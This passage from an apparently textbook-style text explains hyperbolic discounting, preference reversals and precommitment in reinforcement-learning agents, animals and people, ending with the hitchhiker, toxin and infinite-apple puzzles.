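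Foresight doesn't remove the bias. As Evans and colleagues point out, if there were no detour, Beth could reach the café only by passing the shop. She would then either settle for another doughnut shop slightly closer to her starting point or, if she valued the café enough, set out for it and correctly predict that she would resist the doughnuts. The choice between 100 and 150 has no detour, so a sophisticated agent takes the 100 just as a naive one does. But the sophisticated agent has known for six days that it would, and it might have given up some reward to avoid the choice.

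Skalse and Abate's gym example for hyperbolic discounters adds a third kind of agent. With k at 1, buying a membership and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to an agent at the front desk. Once inside, the agent values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home. A naive agent buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees this and doesn't buy. A *resolute* agent buys the membership and exercises.

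The resolute agent always measures delay from the front desk, whereas the naive and sophisticated agents measure it from their current state. Once inside, the resolute agent therefore still halves the cost of exercising and divides the benefits by three, which gives −8 + 10 = 2. It may act differently in the same state depending on when it got there. The definition describes its choices, but leaves open whether an agent could stick to them without outside enforcement once it came to prefer something else.

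Evaluated at the front desk, the resolute agent's policy is worth 1, the sophisticated agent's 0 and the naive agent's −1. Inside the gym, however, exercising is worth −1 and leaving is worth 0, so by that valuation the resolute agent makes a mistake by exercising. Skalse and Abate conclude that under non-exponential discounting there is no single answer to which policy is best.

Lattimore and Hutter propose that an agent that knows how its weights will change should treat its later selves as the other players in a game, with one player for each time step. In their example, an agent can take a reward of 4 now, or take 1 now and carry on. If it carries on, its next self chooses between 3 at once and 1 followed by 3. The first self gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2, so taking 4 now is worth 8. Carrying on is worth 9 if the next self waits for the later 3, and 5 if it takes 3 at once.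 But the next self gives the second and third steps weights of 3 and 1, so it values taking 3 at once at 9 and waiting at 6. Because the next self won't wait, the first self should take the 4.

A policy found by working backwards like this is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*. No player can do better by its own weights if it changes its one action while the others keep to theirs. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one such policy exists even when the game never ends, provided that rewards in the far future eventually stop mattering. But there may be several. The agent that waited forever has exactly two. One collects at the first odd-numbered step it reaches and yields 1/2, and the other collects at the first even-numbered step and yields 2/3. The agent's first self could choose the better one by waiting a step, but in general it is unclear how the selves would settle on the same policy.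 Lattimore and Hutter regard this as another reason to use consistent discounting.

### Hyperbolic agents in reinforcement learning

Standard learning algorithms multiply the value of the next state by γ, but a hyperbolic discounter has no single γ to use there. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, got round this by treating the hyperbolic curve as an average of exponential ones:

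1/(1 + t) = ∫₀¹ γ^t dγ.

Averaging exponential discounts over many discount factors can produce a hyperbolic discount. If γ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of γ is 1/2 and the average of γ² is 1/3, which match the hyperbolic discount 1/(1 + t) at delays of one and two steps. The agent in "Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons" (2019) learned a separate set of values for each of several discount factors and acted on a weighted sum of them. Kurth-Nelson and Redish had modelled animal choice in a similar way ten years earlier.

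Fedus and colleagues justified the hyperbolic curve with Sozou's 1998 argument about risk. An agent that may die before it collects a reward should discount the reward by its chance of surviving until then. If the danger at each step is known and constant, this gives exponential discounting. If the agent is unsure how great the danger is, and the probability it assigns to larger dangers falls off exponentially, its chance of surviving t steps is 1/(1 + kt). The researchers tested this in a small environment called Pathworld, where the agent chooses one of several paths. Path i gives a reward of i at the end but is i² steps long, and the danger changes between episodes without the agent observing it. The hyperbolic agent estimated the paths' values almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the most accurate single discount factor.

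This argument can justify the shape of the curve but not the reversal. An agent that has survived six days has learned that the danger is probably low. With k at 1, its chance of surviving a seventh day is (1/8)/(1/7), or 7/8, so at C it should value the 150 at about 131 and wait, as it planned to. The ratios between its weights stay the same, as Lattimore and Hutter's condition requires. The agent would reverse only if it returned each morning to its original uncertainty about the danger. Pathworld couldn't show this, because its agent chooses only once.

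The hyperbolic agent beat Rainbow, a strong standard agent, on 14 of 19 sampled Atari games. But Fedus and colleagues also built a version that learned values for many discount factors and acted on exponentially discounted values, and it did about as well. The improvement seems to have come from learning about several time horizons at once, with hyperbolic choice adding little.

Lesmana and Pun (2021) deal more directly with the reversals in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*. Standard algorithms rely on Bellman's principle of optimality, by which the remainder of the best plan is always the best plan for the time that remains. This principle fails for an agent whose preferences are inconsistent over time. For problems of fixed length, Lesmana and Pun's algorithms find a subgame-perfect policy by working backwards from the last decision.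 They tested the algorithms on an investor who wants a high expected return with little variance. This goal is inconsistent over time even without hyperbolic discounting, because the variance of the final outcome is not a sum of separate rewards. A designer who changes what an agent maximises can therefore introduce reversals unintentionally.

### Change of preference or weakness of will

A naive hyperbolic agent takes its highest-valued option at every moment, yet at C it abandons a plan it had held for days, without learning anything new. This isn't akrasia, though it looks like weakness of will, because the agent is acting on its current judgement. It values the 100 above the 150 when it takes the 100, and favoured waiting only earlier.

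In a review of George Ainslie's 2001 book *Breakdown of Will*, also titled *Breakdown of Will*, Scott-Kakures objects, referring to Jon Elster, that hyperbolic discounting makes preferences inconsistent over time, whereas philosophers wanted to understand someone who reaches for the bottle while judging that she shouldn't. He adds that a person whose preference has reversed is more likely to think "What the heck". Hanson (2008), in *Hyperbolic Discounting, Selfhood and Irrationality*, similarly argues that Ainslie's model yields only a "deflated" version of akrasia.

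Hyperbolic discounting could still contribute to true akrasia. Suppose an agent judges options by their undiscounted size but acts on their hyperbolically discounted values. It always judges the 150 better. The 150 also has the higher discounted value until a day before C, when the 100 overtakes it, so at C the agent takes the 100 while judging that it should wait. The discounting explains when the lapse happens, but the lapse is akratic only because the designer gave the agent a judgement separate from the values that control it.

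The reversal is also not weakness of will in Holton's sense, which requires an agent to break a resolution it made to defeat an expected inclination. The naive agent doesn't expect to be drawn to the 100, so it has no reason to resolve against it. The sophisticated agent expects this but also expects to give in, so it never intends to wait.

Holton's account of temptation nevertheless includes something like a reversal. A Metapsychology review of his 2009 book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, describes studies in which Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller let children take a less-preferred sweet at once or wait for the one they liked best. When the two were close in value, children who had been especially tempted tended to think less of the sweet they had originally preferred. Holton calls this "judgment shift" and thinks it is often part of resisting temptation. If he is right, a reversal is one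 of the things a resolution has to withstand, and it can occur without the resolution failing.

The hyperbolic agent therefore changes its preference, though the change is odd because the agent's own discount function makes it predictable and no new information prompts it. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* describes economists' notion of impulsiveness in nearly these terms, as a temporary preference for something poorer by the person's usual standards. Ostapiuk (2022) calls such inconsistency weakness of will and criticises standard economics for assuming that it doesn't occur. That use of the term is reasonable, but a designer still needs to distinguish a preference reversal from a failure of judgement to control action, because consistent discounting would fix only the reversal.

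### Ainslie's theory of weakness

Ainslie thinks that preference reversals cause most self-defeating behaviour. According to Scott-Kakures, he objects to the old view that reason fights appetite because it doesn't explain why one or the other wins on a given occasion. The writer John Cheever wrote in his journals that drink disgusted him in the early morning, but that he reached for the whiskey every noon. On Ainslie's account, Cheever was maximising reward at both times, and the whiskey was closer at noon. Ainslie also reports asking roomfuls of people to choose between a cheque for $100 now and one for $200 in three years. More than half usually take the $100, but almost everyone prefers $200 in nine years to $100 in six.

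If people discount this way, we need to explain how they ever resist the smaller reward. Ainslie's answer is that they adopt *personal rules*, which make them choose between whole series of rewards. Suppose the hyperbolic agent at C faces the same choice ten times, once every three days, and treats its present choice as settling the rest. Taking the smaller reward every time is worth 180.6 to it now, and waiting every time is worth 181.9, so it waits, although it would take the 100 if it considered this choice alone. A rule doesn't help an exponential discounter with a factor of 0.6, because it compares 100 with 90 at every choice, and adding up the choices only widens the gap.

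Taking the 100 now and waiting on the nine later occasions is worth 206.9, more than either series, so the agent is tempted to break the rule "just this once". In Ainslie's view, it resists only if it regards today's choice as a precedent. If an exception would lead it to expect more exceptions, it can't count on the 206.9 and risks ending up with the 180.6. On this view, willpower is a kind of bargaining between a person's present and future interests, and breaking the rule puts her trust in herself at risk.

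The philosopher Michael Bratman doubted that this gives anyone a reason to keep the rule. Cheever's abstaining yesterday may be good evidence that he will abstain today. But that evidence only helps him predict what he will do, and he still has to decide whether to do it. The objection is especially strong against an agent with accurate foresight. If its later choices don't depend on today's, it will know this and take the 100.

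Ainslie also replies to the complaint that he has left out akrasia. He suggests that a drinker's belief that abstaining would be better is itself a weak personal rule. Rules are more stable when people think of them as facts about value, so the belief is a failed bargaining move. This may explain why people have such beliefs, but it does less to explain how someone can sincerely hold one and act against it. Scott-Kakures wanted to hear more on this point.

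He also asks whether the discount curve explains akrasia or only describes it. This is a serious worry for people, because researchers infer the curve from the choices it is supposed to explain. It is less serious for an artificial agent whose designer programmed the curve, because changing k would change when the agent's preferences reversed.

### What a fixed discount factor excludes

Most reinforcement-learning agents discount exponentially, using one fixed discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that under exponential discounting the resolute, naive and sophisticated policies are all the same as the optimal one. An exponential discounter may take a smaller reward because it is close, but it planned to do so all along. It can change its ranking when it learns something or corrects a bad estimate, but such a change is not a preference reversal.

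The guarantee depends on the discount factor, γ, staying fixed. Fedus and colleagues note that researchers have begun to adjust γ during training. If a designer raises it from 0.6 to 0.7, a later reward that the agent valued at 90 becomes worth 105, and the agent drops its plan to take an earlier reward worth 100. A limited planning horizon can also cause reversals, as it did for the agent that waited forever. Lattimore and Hutter show that small inconsistencies do limited damage, because the agent's loss, judged by its original preferences, can't be much greater than the sum of the changes in its discount weights. Rounding errors and a distant enough horizon therefore do little harm.

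These results cover agents that choose by comparing discounted values. A network trained with a fixed discount factor γ may never make that comparison when it acts, so fixing γ doesn't guarantee that its preferences will stay the same as a reward comes near.

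## When a maximiser pays to remove its own options

Six days before the choice between 100 and 150, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter prefers the 150 but correctly predicts that it will take the 100. It therefore has a reason to avoid the choice, even if it must give up some reward to do so. Giving up reward to remove an option makes sense only if having the option can make the agent worse off.

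### When removing options cannot help

Suppose an agent will later choose from a finite set of options A, and can now cut this set down to a smaller set B. Let V(x) be the value it now assigns to ending up with option x. Removing options cannot help the agent if five conditions hold:

1. Its values are fixed, so it will rank the options later as it ranks them now.
2. Its beliefs are correct, so it will pick the option that really is best.
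3. Deliberation is free, so a longer list of options costs nothing to consider.
4. It faces finitely many choices.
5. Nobody else reacts to which options it has.

With fixed values and correct beliefs, the agent takes the highest-valued option in whichever set it faces. Because deliberation is free and nobody reacts, an option x is worth V(x) whichever set it comes from. The full set A is therefore worth the maximum of V over A, and the smaller set B is worth the maximum of V over B. The best option in B is also in A, so A is worth at least as much as B. If there are several choices in a row, the same argument applies to the last one, then to each earlier one in turn. The number of choices must be finite so that there is a last one to start from.

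Crockett, Braams and colleagues (2013), in *Restricting Temptations*, put the conclusion more briefly: a rational decision maker whose preferences are consistent over time should never restrict its choices. But consistency over time isn't enough by itself, because any of the conditions can fail:

- If the agent's values will change, it may want to stop its later self from choosing by the new ones.
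- If it expects to make a mistake, it may want to put the mistake out of reach. Suppose the gym agent at the front desk correctly values exercise at 11 but knows that, once inside, it will misjudge exercise at −7 and go home. Joining is then a loss of 1. With a lock that keeps it inside, joining is worth 8.9, so it would pay up to 8.9 for the lock.
- If deliberation is costly, a shorter list saves effort. If a chess program considers half as many moves at each turn, it has only a sixteenth as many sequences to examine when it looks four moves ahead.
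- If there are infinitely many choices, there may be no last choice for the proof to start from, and keeping every option open can leave the agent worse off.
- If others predict or respond to what the agent can do, losing an option may change their behaviour in its favour.

### What the lock is worth

Adding a state N to the earlier example lets us measure how much reward the agent would give up to avoid a preference reversal. Six days before the choice point C, the agent can go to N instead, where it will receive the 150 on the same day as before but will never be offered the 100. The agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1.

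The sophisticated agent knows that it would take the 100 at C, so it values going to C at 100/7, or 14.29. It values going to N at 150/8, or 18.75. It would therefore give up to 4.46 in present value to reach N. It would also choose N for a smaller reward, as long as this was more than about 114.

The naive agent expects to wait for the 150 at C, so it values C and N equally at 18.75 and would give up no reward for the lock. A resolute agent wouldn't either, because it will in fact wait. So an agent that refuses the lock may not need it, or may wrongly predict that it will wait.

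The price also depends on when the agent can buy:

| Days before C | Value of C | Value of N | Most the agent would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.23 | 4.69 | 1.46 |
| 6 | 14.29 | 18.75 | 4.46 |
| 4 | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| 3 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| 2 | 33.33 | 37.5 | 4.17 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 0 | 100 | 75 | 0 |

A day before C, the lock is worthless to the agent, and at C the agent would pay up to 25 to remove it. Far in advance, N is worth almost one and a half times as much as C, but both values are so small that the agent will pay little for the lock.

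A fine for taking the 100 can replace the lock only if it is more than 25, because at C the agent values the 100 at 100 and the 150 at 75. A fine of 30 makes the agent wait. With a fine of 20, taking the 100 is still worth 80, so the agent takes it and pays the fine. Six days earlier, the agent would refuse the fine of 20 even if it were free to set up, because it would reduce the value of going to C from 14.29 to 11.43.

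### Removing options from longer problems

The harm from an option can grow quickly over several choices in a row. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, study agents that multiply whatever is immediate by a factor b and otherwise don't discount. Suppose b is 2, and the agent can stop at any of five successive stops, which offer rewards of 1, 1.9, 3.61, 6.86 and 13.03. At the fourth stop, the immediate 6.86 counts as 13.72, so the agent would take it rather than go on for 13.03. At the third stop, the agent knows that going on would get it only 6.86, so it would take the 3.61, which counts as 7.22. The same reasoning applies at the first two stops, so the agent takes the 1 at once.

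A naive agent does better here. It keeps going because it expects to reach the 13.03, and gives in only at the fourth stop, where it collects 6.86. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when the aim is to collect rewards, a naive agent always gets at least 1/b of the best possible total, whereas a sophisticated agent may get an exponentially small fraction of it, so foresight does not replace the ability to commit oneself. The reverse holds when the aim is to reach a goal at the lowest cost. The sophisticated agent's cost is then never more than b times the minimum, while the naive agent's can be exponentially higher.

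If the agent in the example can't stop at the fourth stop, it will go on from there to the reward of 13.03. Continuing is then better at every earlier stop too, so the agent collects 13.03 instead of 1. At the start, it would sacrifice up to about 5.5 in immediate reward to have that one option removed.

The general theorem covers any problem with more than b states and no loops. For any k above 2, someone who deletes at most 2/k of the moves can ensure that a sophisticated agent collects at least n^(−k) of the best possible reward, where n is the number of states. With k at 20 and 1,000 states, this means deleting at most a tenth of the moves, and the guaranteed share is only one part in 10^60. With no moves deleted, however, a longer version of the example with b at 2 could leave the agent with about one part in 10^300. The same paper shows that *adding* direct routes that carry no reward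 can guarantee the agent 1/(bn) of the best total, which is one part in 2,000 for the same n and b.

A larger reward can also stop an agent from starting a task by making a bad option usable. In another of the paper's examples, an agent with b at 2 must spend 3 units of effort to reach a midpoint. From there, it can finish by spending another 3, or delay with a free step and then spend 5. If the final reward is 9, the agent would give up after the free step, because the 5 would feel like 10. It foresees this, so at the midpoint it would spend the 3. At the start, the whole task feels like 6 + 3 = 9, so the agent begins. If the reward is 10, the agent would no longer give up after the free step, so it would take that step at the midpoint. The whole task now feels like 6 + 5 = 11, so the agent refuses to start. Removing the free step would make it start for any reward of 9 or more.

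Albers and Kraft (2017), in *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning*, compare deletions with penalties for naive agents. In their example, a student can pass a course by giving one presentation (effort 3) or by doing homework every week (effort 1 each time). She counts future effort at a third of its size. Doing the homework now and presenting next week feels like 1 + 1 = 2, compared with 3 for presenting now, so she always puts off the presentation and does ten pieces of homework in a ten-week course. A fee of slightly more than 1 for each piece of homework would make her present in the first week, provided she cared enough about passing, and she would never pay the fee.

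Albers and Kraft prove that the designer of a task can always set penalties so that the agent never incurs them. Compared with deleting options, penalties can reduce the final reward needed to get an agent with present bias β to finish by up to a factor of 1/β. They have this advantage because deleting a shortcut can remove a naive agent's motive to keep working, which may be that it expects to take the shortcut later. A small penalty can stop the agent from taking the shortcut today while leaving it attractive as a plan for tomorrow. But this method relies on the agent wrongly predicting its own behaviour, so it suits a teacher or a designer better than an agent that wants to bind itself.

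### Learning to precommit

The lock-buying agents described so far work out in advance what they will do. In *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2010) asked whether an agent could instead learn to precommit from experience. Their agent starts in state P, from which it can move to C or N. It learns a value for each state by temporal-difference learning, which corrects stored values after each move, much as the habitual gym agent did.

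They tested four models that other researchers or they themselves had proposed to explain how animals could discount hyperbolically. The models differ in how they carry value back through a delay:

- The average-reward model subtracts the average reward per time step for each step of delay.
- The HDTD model (for "hyperbolically discounted temporal difference") turns a value V into VR/(V + R) at each step, where R is the average reward per trial.
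- The semi-Markov model treats a whole wait as one state and divides the value by 1 plus the length of the wait.
- The μAgents model runs many exponential learners in parallel, each with its own discount factor, and chooses by the average of their values.

Only the μAgents model learned to precommit. The other three store a single number for each state, and their discounting over a wait doesn't change which of two states is worth more. An agent that prefers the smaller reward at C values C above N at the end of the wait, so it also values C above N at the start, and never prefers N at P.

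In the running example, the semi-Markov agent values the 100 at 100 and the 150 at 75 when it reaches C. Six days earlier, it divides both values by 7, which gives 14.3 for C and 10.7 for N. A true hyperbolic discounter applies a single discount over the full seven days, so it divides the 150 by 8 and gets 18.75. The semi-Markov model discounts the 150 too heavily because it restarts the discount curve in each state.

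A version of the μAgents model with only two learners is enough to show how it avoids this. One learner has a discount factor of 0.2 and the other 0.9:

| | Factor 0.2 | Factor 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At C: the 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| At C: the 150 | 30 | 135 | 82.5 |
| Six days earlier: C | 0.006 | 53.1 | 26.6 |
| Six days earlier: N | 0.002 | 71.7 | 35.9 |

At C, the average is higher for the 100, but six days earlier it is higher for N. Each learner's discounting preserves its own ranking, so the impatient learner always ranks the 100 higher and the patient one the 150. The average reverses because six extra days of discounting make the impatient learner's values so small that they hardly affect it.

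When many learners have discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average discounting comes close to the hyperbolic curve with k = 1, as in Fedus and colleagues' agent. Kurth-Nelson and Redish used 1,000 learners and offered a reward of 10 after one time step or 50 after 50 steps. The agent chose the 10 over the 50 by 5.2 to 1. When it could precommit 100 steps beforehand, it chose the option that led only to the 50 over the option that left both rewards available, by 2.3 to 1.

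Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014), in *Discounting of reward sequences*, dispute the verdict on HDTD, a model that Alexander and Brown devised. They report that it does precommit if R stands for the reward still to come on the current trial, although they had not published these simulations. The running example suggests why this could work. If R is 100 on the way to C and 150 on the way to N, the model discounts the two waits at different rates, and six days before C it values C at 14.29 and N at 18.75. With the same R for both, C always stays ahead. Zarr and colleagues then had 25 people value series of hypothetical payments. A model that discounts each payment separately and adds them up, as μAgents does, generally fitted the results better than HDTD did. Precommitment is therefore possible without parallel learners, but it requires more information than one value per state and one discounting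 rule for all of them.

### Binding without foreseeing temptation

The μAgents model contains no prediction that the agent will be tempted at C. The agent goes to C many times and usually takes the smaller reward, so the stored value of C comes to reflect this. It learns the value of N in the same way, and at P it prefers N because N has the higher average value. It chooses like a sophisticated agent, but only because its past choices have shaped its values.

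Kurth-Nelson and Redish point out in their 2012 review that some psychologists assume precommitment requires insight into one's own future impulsiveness, but say it is unknown how far this is true. Their 2010 paper suggests ways to find out. Learned precommitment should need repeated experience of the outcomes and should continue when the agent is distracted. Precommitment that relies on looking ahead could occur in a new situation, but should suffer when another task occupies working memory.

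The review also describes an agent in which precommitment comes from a conflict between systems. Suppose a deliberative system discounts exponentially with a factor of 0.9, so at C it values the 150 at 135. A Pavlovian system adds 50 to any immediately available reward, which raises the 100 to 150, and the agent takes it. Six days earlier, no reward is immediately available, so the Pavlovian system adds nothing. If the deliberative system can predict what will happen at C, it values C at 53.1 and N at 71.7, and the agent would give up as much as 18.6 in value for the lock, even though its deliberative values never reverse.

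The simulations also predict that precommitment will become more common as the delay before C grows. It should also be more common when the tempting reward is small and immediate and the alternative is large and distant, even if the agent's preference between them at C stays the same.

The effect of impatience on precommitment depends on the delay. In the running example, an agent with k at 0.4 would wait at C anyway, so it has no use for the lock. A day and a half before C, an agent with k at 1 would pay up to 2.86 for the lock, while one with k at 5 still prefers to go to C. Six days before C, both would pay for the lock. Kurth-Nelson and Redish conclude that addicts who discount steeply may be willing to precommit if someone offers them the chance early enough.

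Precommitment was also sensitive to small differences in the discount curve. When Kurth-Nelson and Redish used 100 learners instead of 1,000, the curve looked almost the same, but the agent stopped precommitting under the settings they used. Raising the most patient learner's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 restored precommitment. Over long delays, nearly all the remaining value comes from the most patient learners, so one of them can determine whether the agent precommits. The 2012 review makes the same point with two real people whose choices both fitted a hyperbola with k close to 1. From their measured curves, it predicts that if offered $100 in six days or $150 in seven, one should refuse to precommit and the other should want to, though neither had been offered the chance.

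### Binding against one's own mistakes

A learning agent may also avoid a choice because it expects to choose badly. Many reinforcement-learning agents *explore*, meaning they sometimes act at random to discover whether another action is better. This randomness can be risky where one wrong action does a lot of damage.

Suppose an agent can take a safe route worth 8 or go to a junction with two actions, one worth 10 and the other −20. At the junction, it explores a fifth of the time by choosing between the two at random, so it takes the bad action one time in ten. The junction is really worth

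0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7,

which is less than 8. A learner that counts its own exploration takes the safe route. If it could have the bad action removed, the junction would be worth 10, so it would pay up to 2 for the removal. A learner that ignores exploration values the junction at 10 already. It goes there, receives 7 on average, and would pay nothing for the removal.

Both kinds of learner are common. *On-policy* methods such as Sarsa update the value of an action using the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action is random. *Off-policy* methods such as Q-learning use the highest-valued action in the next state, whether or not the agent takes it. An on-policy agent can therefore learn to avoid a choice it tends to get wrong. It has less reason to do so as exploration declines. At an exploration rate of one tenth, the agent takes the bad action one time in twenty, so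 the junction is worth 8.5 and the agent goes there.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) used this difference in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, an early set of small test environments for reinforcement-learning agents. In one of them, an agent crosses a grid to reach gold worth 50 points and can drink whisky worth 5 on the way. Drinking raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so it moves mostly at random and takes much longer to reach the gold. An off-policy learner counts only the 5 points gained from the whisky, because it values each state as though it would act perfectly from then on. An on-policy learner can be expected to learn that drinking is a mistake. The test is now mainly of historical interest, but it separated the ability to choose well from the easily confused ability to allow for one's own future mistakes.

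### When resisting is costly

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, gave a reason to remove options that involves neither a preference reversal nor a mistake. In their theory, an available temptation is unpleasant to resist. They give each option x a value u(x), which is what it would be worth if it were the only option, and a temptation value v(x). A set of options A is then worth

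W(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where both maxima run over the options in A. The agent chooses the option with the highest u + v, and bears a cost equal to the difference between the strongest temptation available and the temptation value of what it chooses.

Suppose that, for the diner choosing between dessert and a good night's sleep, going to bed has a u of 10 and a v of 0, while dessert has a u of 4 and a v of 5. The totals are 10 and 9, so she goes to bed. But she has to resist a temptation of 5, so the evening is worth 10 − 5 = 5. If nobody had offered her dessert, it would have been worth 10. She would therefore give up as much as 5 units of utility to keep dessert off the menu, even though she wouldn't order it.

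If the dessert is more tempting, with a v of 8, its total rises to 12 and she orders it. The evening is now worth 12 − 8 = 4, which is the u of dessert. She bears no cost of resisting because she doesn't resist, but she would still pay up to 6 to avoid the offer.

This can distinguish the theory from preference reversal. In a single choice like the one at C, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter pays only to remove an option it would otherwise take. An agent with temptation costs may also pay to remove an option it would turn down.

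An agent with these values can still be a strict maximiser with stable preferences. The proof fails for it because the value of going to bed depends on which other options are available. An engineer could build such an agent by subtracting reward whenever it passes up a tempting option. Without that kind of penalty, or a real burden such as extra computation, an artificial agent would lose nothing by resisting temptation.

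### Pigeons that remove a choice

Experiments with pigeons provided early evidence that animals precommit. In *Commitment, choice and self-control*, Rachlin and Green (1972) offered pigeons either two seconds of access to grain immediately or four seconds after a four-second delay. The birds invariably took the smaller amount. In a second arrangement, the birds chose T seconds beforehand between facing this choice and being restricted to the larger, later amount. They chose the restriction when T was long, but when T was short they kept the choice and took the smaller amount.

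A preference reversal should produce this pattern. A hyperbolic discounter with k at 1 per second would value the two rewards at 2/(1 + T) and 4/(5 + T), and switch to the restriction when T passed three seconds. An exponential discounter that takes the smaller amount at T = 0 would not choose the restriction at any T.

*Impulse control in pigeons* (Ainslie, 1974) reported a similar experiment. A pigeon got a small amount of food immediately if it pecked a key, and a larger amount later if it didn't. Most of the birds pecked on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then added a key of another colour that came on earlier. If the bird pecked this key, the tempting option didn't appear. Three of the ten birds pecked it consistently. They did not peck it when it had no effect on whether the tempting option appeared, so they weren't pecking it merely because it was there.

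The result suggests that precommitment is possible without much reasoning but is far from automatic. Seven of the ten birds didn't learn it, although they faced the same temptation as the other three. Because the birds had to learn what the early key did, the experiment fits Kurth-Nelson and Redish's account of learned precommitment, but it doesn't rule out that the successful birds anticipated the temptation in some way.

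Pigeons will also commit themselves to a penalty. In *Commitment using punishment* (1996), the birds could choose to be punished if they later took the smaller, sooner reward. Unlike Rachlin and Green's birds, they could still take that reward, and when they occasionally did, they were punished and also lost the larger one. A penalty therefore makes an agent's occasional lapses worse, while removing the option prevents them.

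### People who remove a choice

Crockett and colleagues compared precommitment with willpower in men choosing between erotic pictures. Each man rated the pictures in advance, and his ratings were used to give him a small reward he liked slightly and a large one he liked a lot. The small reward was available immediately and the large one after a delay. All trials were the same length, so taking the small reward saved no time, and a participant who wanted the most reward should always have waited.

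The experiment had four tasks. In the Willpower task, the men had to keep resisting a small reward that stayed available throughout the delay. In the Choice task, they picked one reward at the start and could not switch. In the Precommitment task, they could remove the small reward and so commit themselves to waiting. In the Opt-Out task, they could say they would wait but could change their minds at any time.

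In a behavioural study of 58 men and a smaller study with brain scans, the men obtained the large reward more often in the Precommitment task than in the Willpower or Opt-Out tasks. In the Opt-Out task, many decided to wait and then gave up, more often when the delay was longer. They had known the length of the delay when they decided, so all they had learned since was what waiting felt like. In the larger study, the men also obtained the large reward more often in the Precommitment task than in the Choice task, but the difference was not significant in the smaller study. Choosing the large reward in the Choice task is also binding, which may explain why results in the two tasks were close.

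Crockett and colleagues also found that more impulsive men gained more from precommitment, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.50 in the two studies. This agrees with the idea that only agents who would otherwise give in to temptation need to precommit. But the correlation comes partly from how the researchers measured impulsivity and gain. They measured impulsivity by how often a man took the small reward in the Willpower task, and gain by comparing the Precommitment task with an average that included the Willpower task. A man who happened to do badly in the Willpower task would therefore seem both more impulsive and more helped by precommitment.

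Precommitting was free in this experiment, so the results don't show how much people would pay to do it. Crockett and colleagues cite two studies in which people accepted a disadvantage to precommit. Shoppers bought cigarettes and junk food in small packs when large packs would have been cheaper, and students set themselves deadlines with penalties.

*Conquering the inner couch potato* (Studer, Koch and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to effort. It tested 59 men, aged 18 to 77, with similar rewards. In the effort task, the larger reward required two, four or six squeezes of a hand-held device, each at at least half the man's maximum strength, while the smaller one required none. Every trial allowed six seconds for squeezing, so the larger reward took more effort but no more time. In the delay task, the larger reward required a wait of four, seven or ten seconds. The men could abandon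 the larger reward at any point, unless they had removed the smaller one beforehand. In the effort task, they often removed the smaller reward, and they obtained the larger one more often when they had this option.

The researchers also asked why people precommit. The *willpower hypothesis* is that people precommit when they expect to give in to temptation. The *motivation hypothesis* is that they precommit when they already prefer the harder option but the easy alternative reduces their motivation to pursue it. To see how the predictions differ, suppose the larger reward is worth 6 to someone after allowing for the effort, the smaller one is worth 4, and willpower reduces the pull of the smaller one to 3.2. He is unlikely to give in, so he has little reason to precommit under the willpower hypothesis. He does have a reason under the motivation hypothesis, because the smaller reward cuts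 his net motivation from 6 to 2. If the larger reward is worth only 3, he is likely to give in, and the predictions are reversed.

The men's decisions fitted the motivation hypothesis, not the willpower hypothesis. The men seem to have removed options they were already inclined to reject, which counts against the view that people precommit only because they expect their preferences to reverse. Their behaviour is closer to that of Gul and Pesendorfer's diner, who would pay to have a dessert taken off the menu even though she won't order it.

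Human precommitment may also be closer to that of an agent that allows for its own mistakes. A strict maximiser gains nothing when the better option's lead in value grows from 2 to 6, because it takes that option either way. But Studer and colleagues model people's choices as partly random, with people more likely to choose the better option when its lead is larger. If a lead of 2 gives someone an 88% chance of choosing the larger reward, removing the smaller reward eliminates the 12% chance of choosing it by mistake.

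## Whether a resolution can bind without outside enforcement

Locks, fines and detours keep an agent to its plan by changing something other than its decision. A resolution would need only the decision, so if it worked, it would require the fewest resources of any form of self-binding. It can be useful even to an agent that makes no mistakes and whose preferences never reverse, because deciding each step separately can leave the agent worse off than following a plan.

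### Three cases where binding pays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at night. A passing driver would take him home for a reward, but he can pay it only after he arrives. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does anything that would be worse for himself. Suppose getting home is worth 1,000 to him and the reward costs 100. Once home, he would be better off not paying, so he would not pay. The driver can see this in his face and leaves him in the desert, where he gets 0. A traveller who would pay on arrival gets home and ends up with 900. Decision theorists call this case Parfit's hitchhiker.

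In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983), a billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks her intention at midnight, and the billionaire pays in the morning if she has it. By the afternoon, drinking would only make her ill, so she won't drink. She can foresee this at midnight, so she seems unable to form the intention. Kavka ruled out outside incentives, such as a contract that would penalise her for not drinking.

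Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that she soon finishes deciding about all of them. If she takes infinitely many, she must leave Eden. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, adds payoffs. The first piece is worth 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and leaving Eden is worth −10. Whatever Eve does about the other pieces, she gains the value of each piece by taking it, because one piece makes no difference to whether she takes infinitely many. She therefore takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9.

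The table counts the day's illness as a loss of 1,000.

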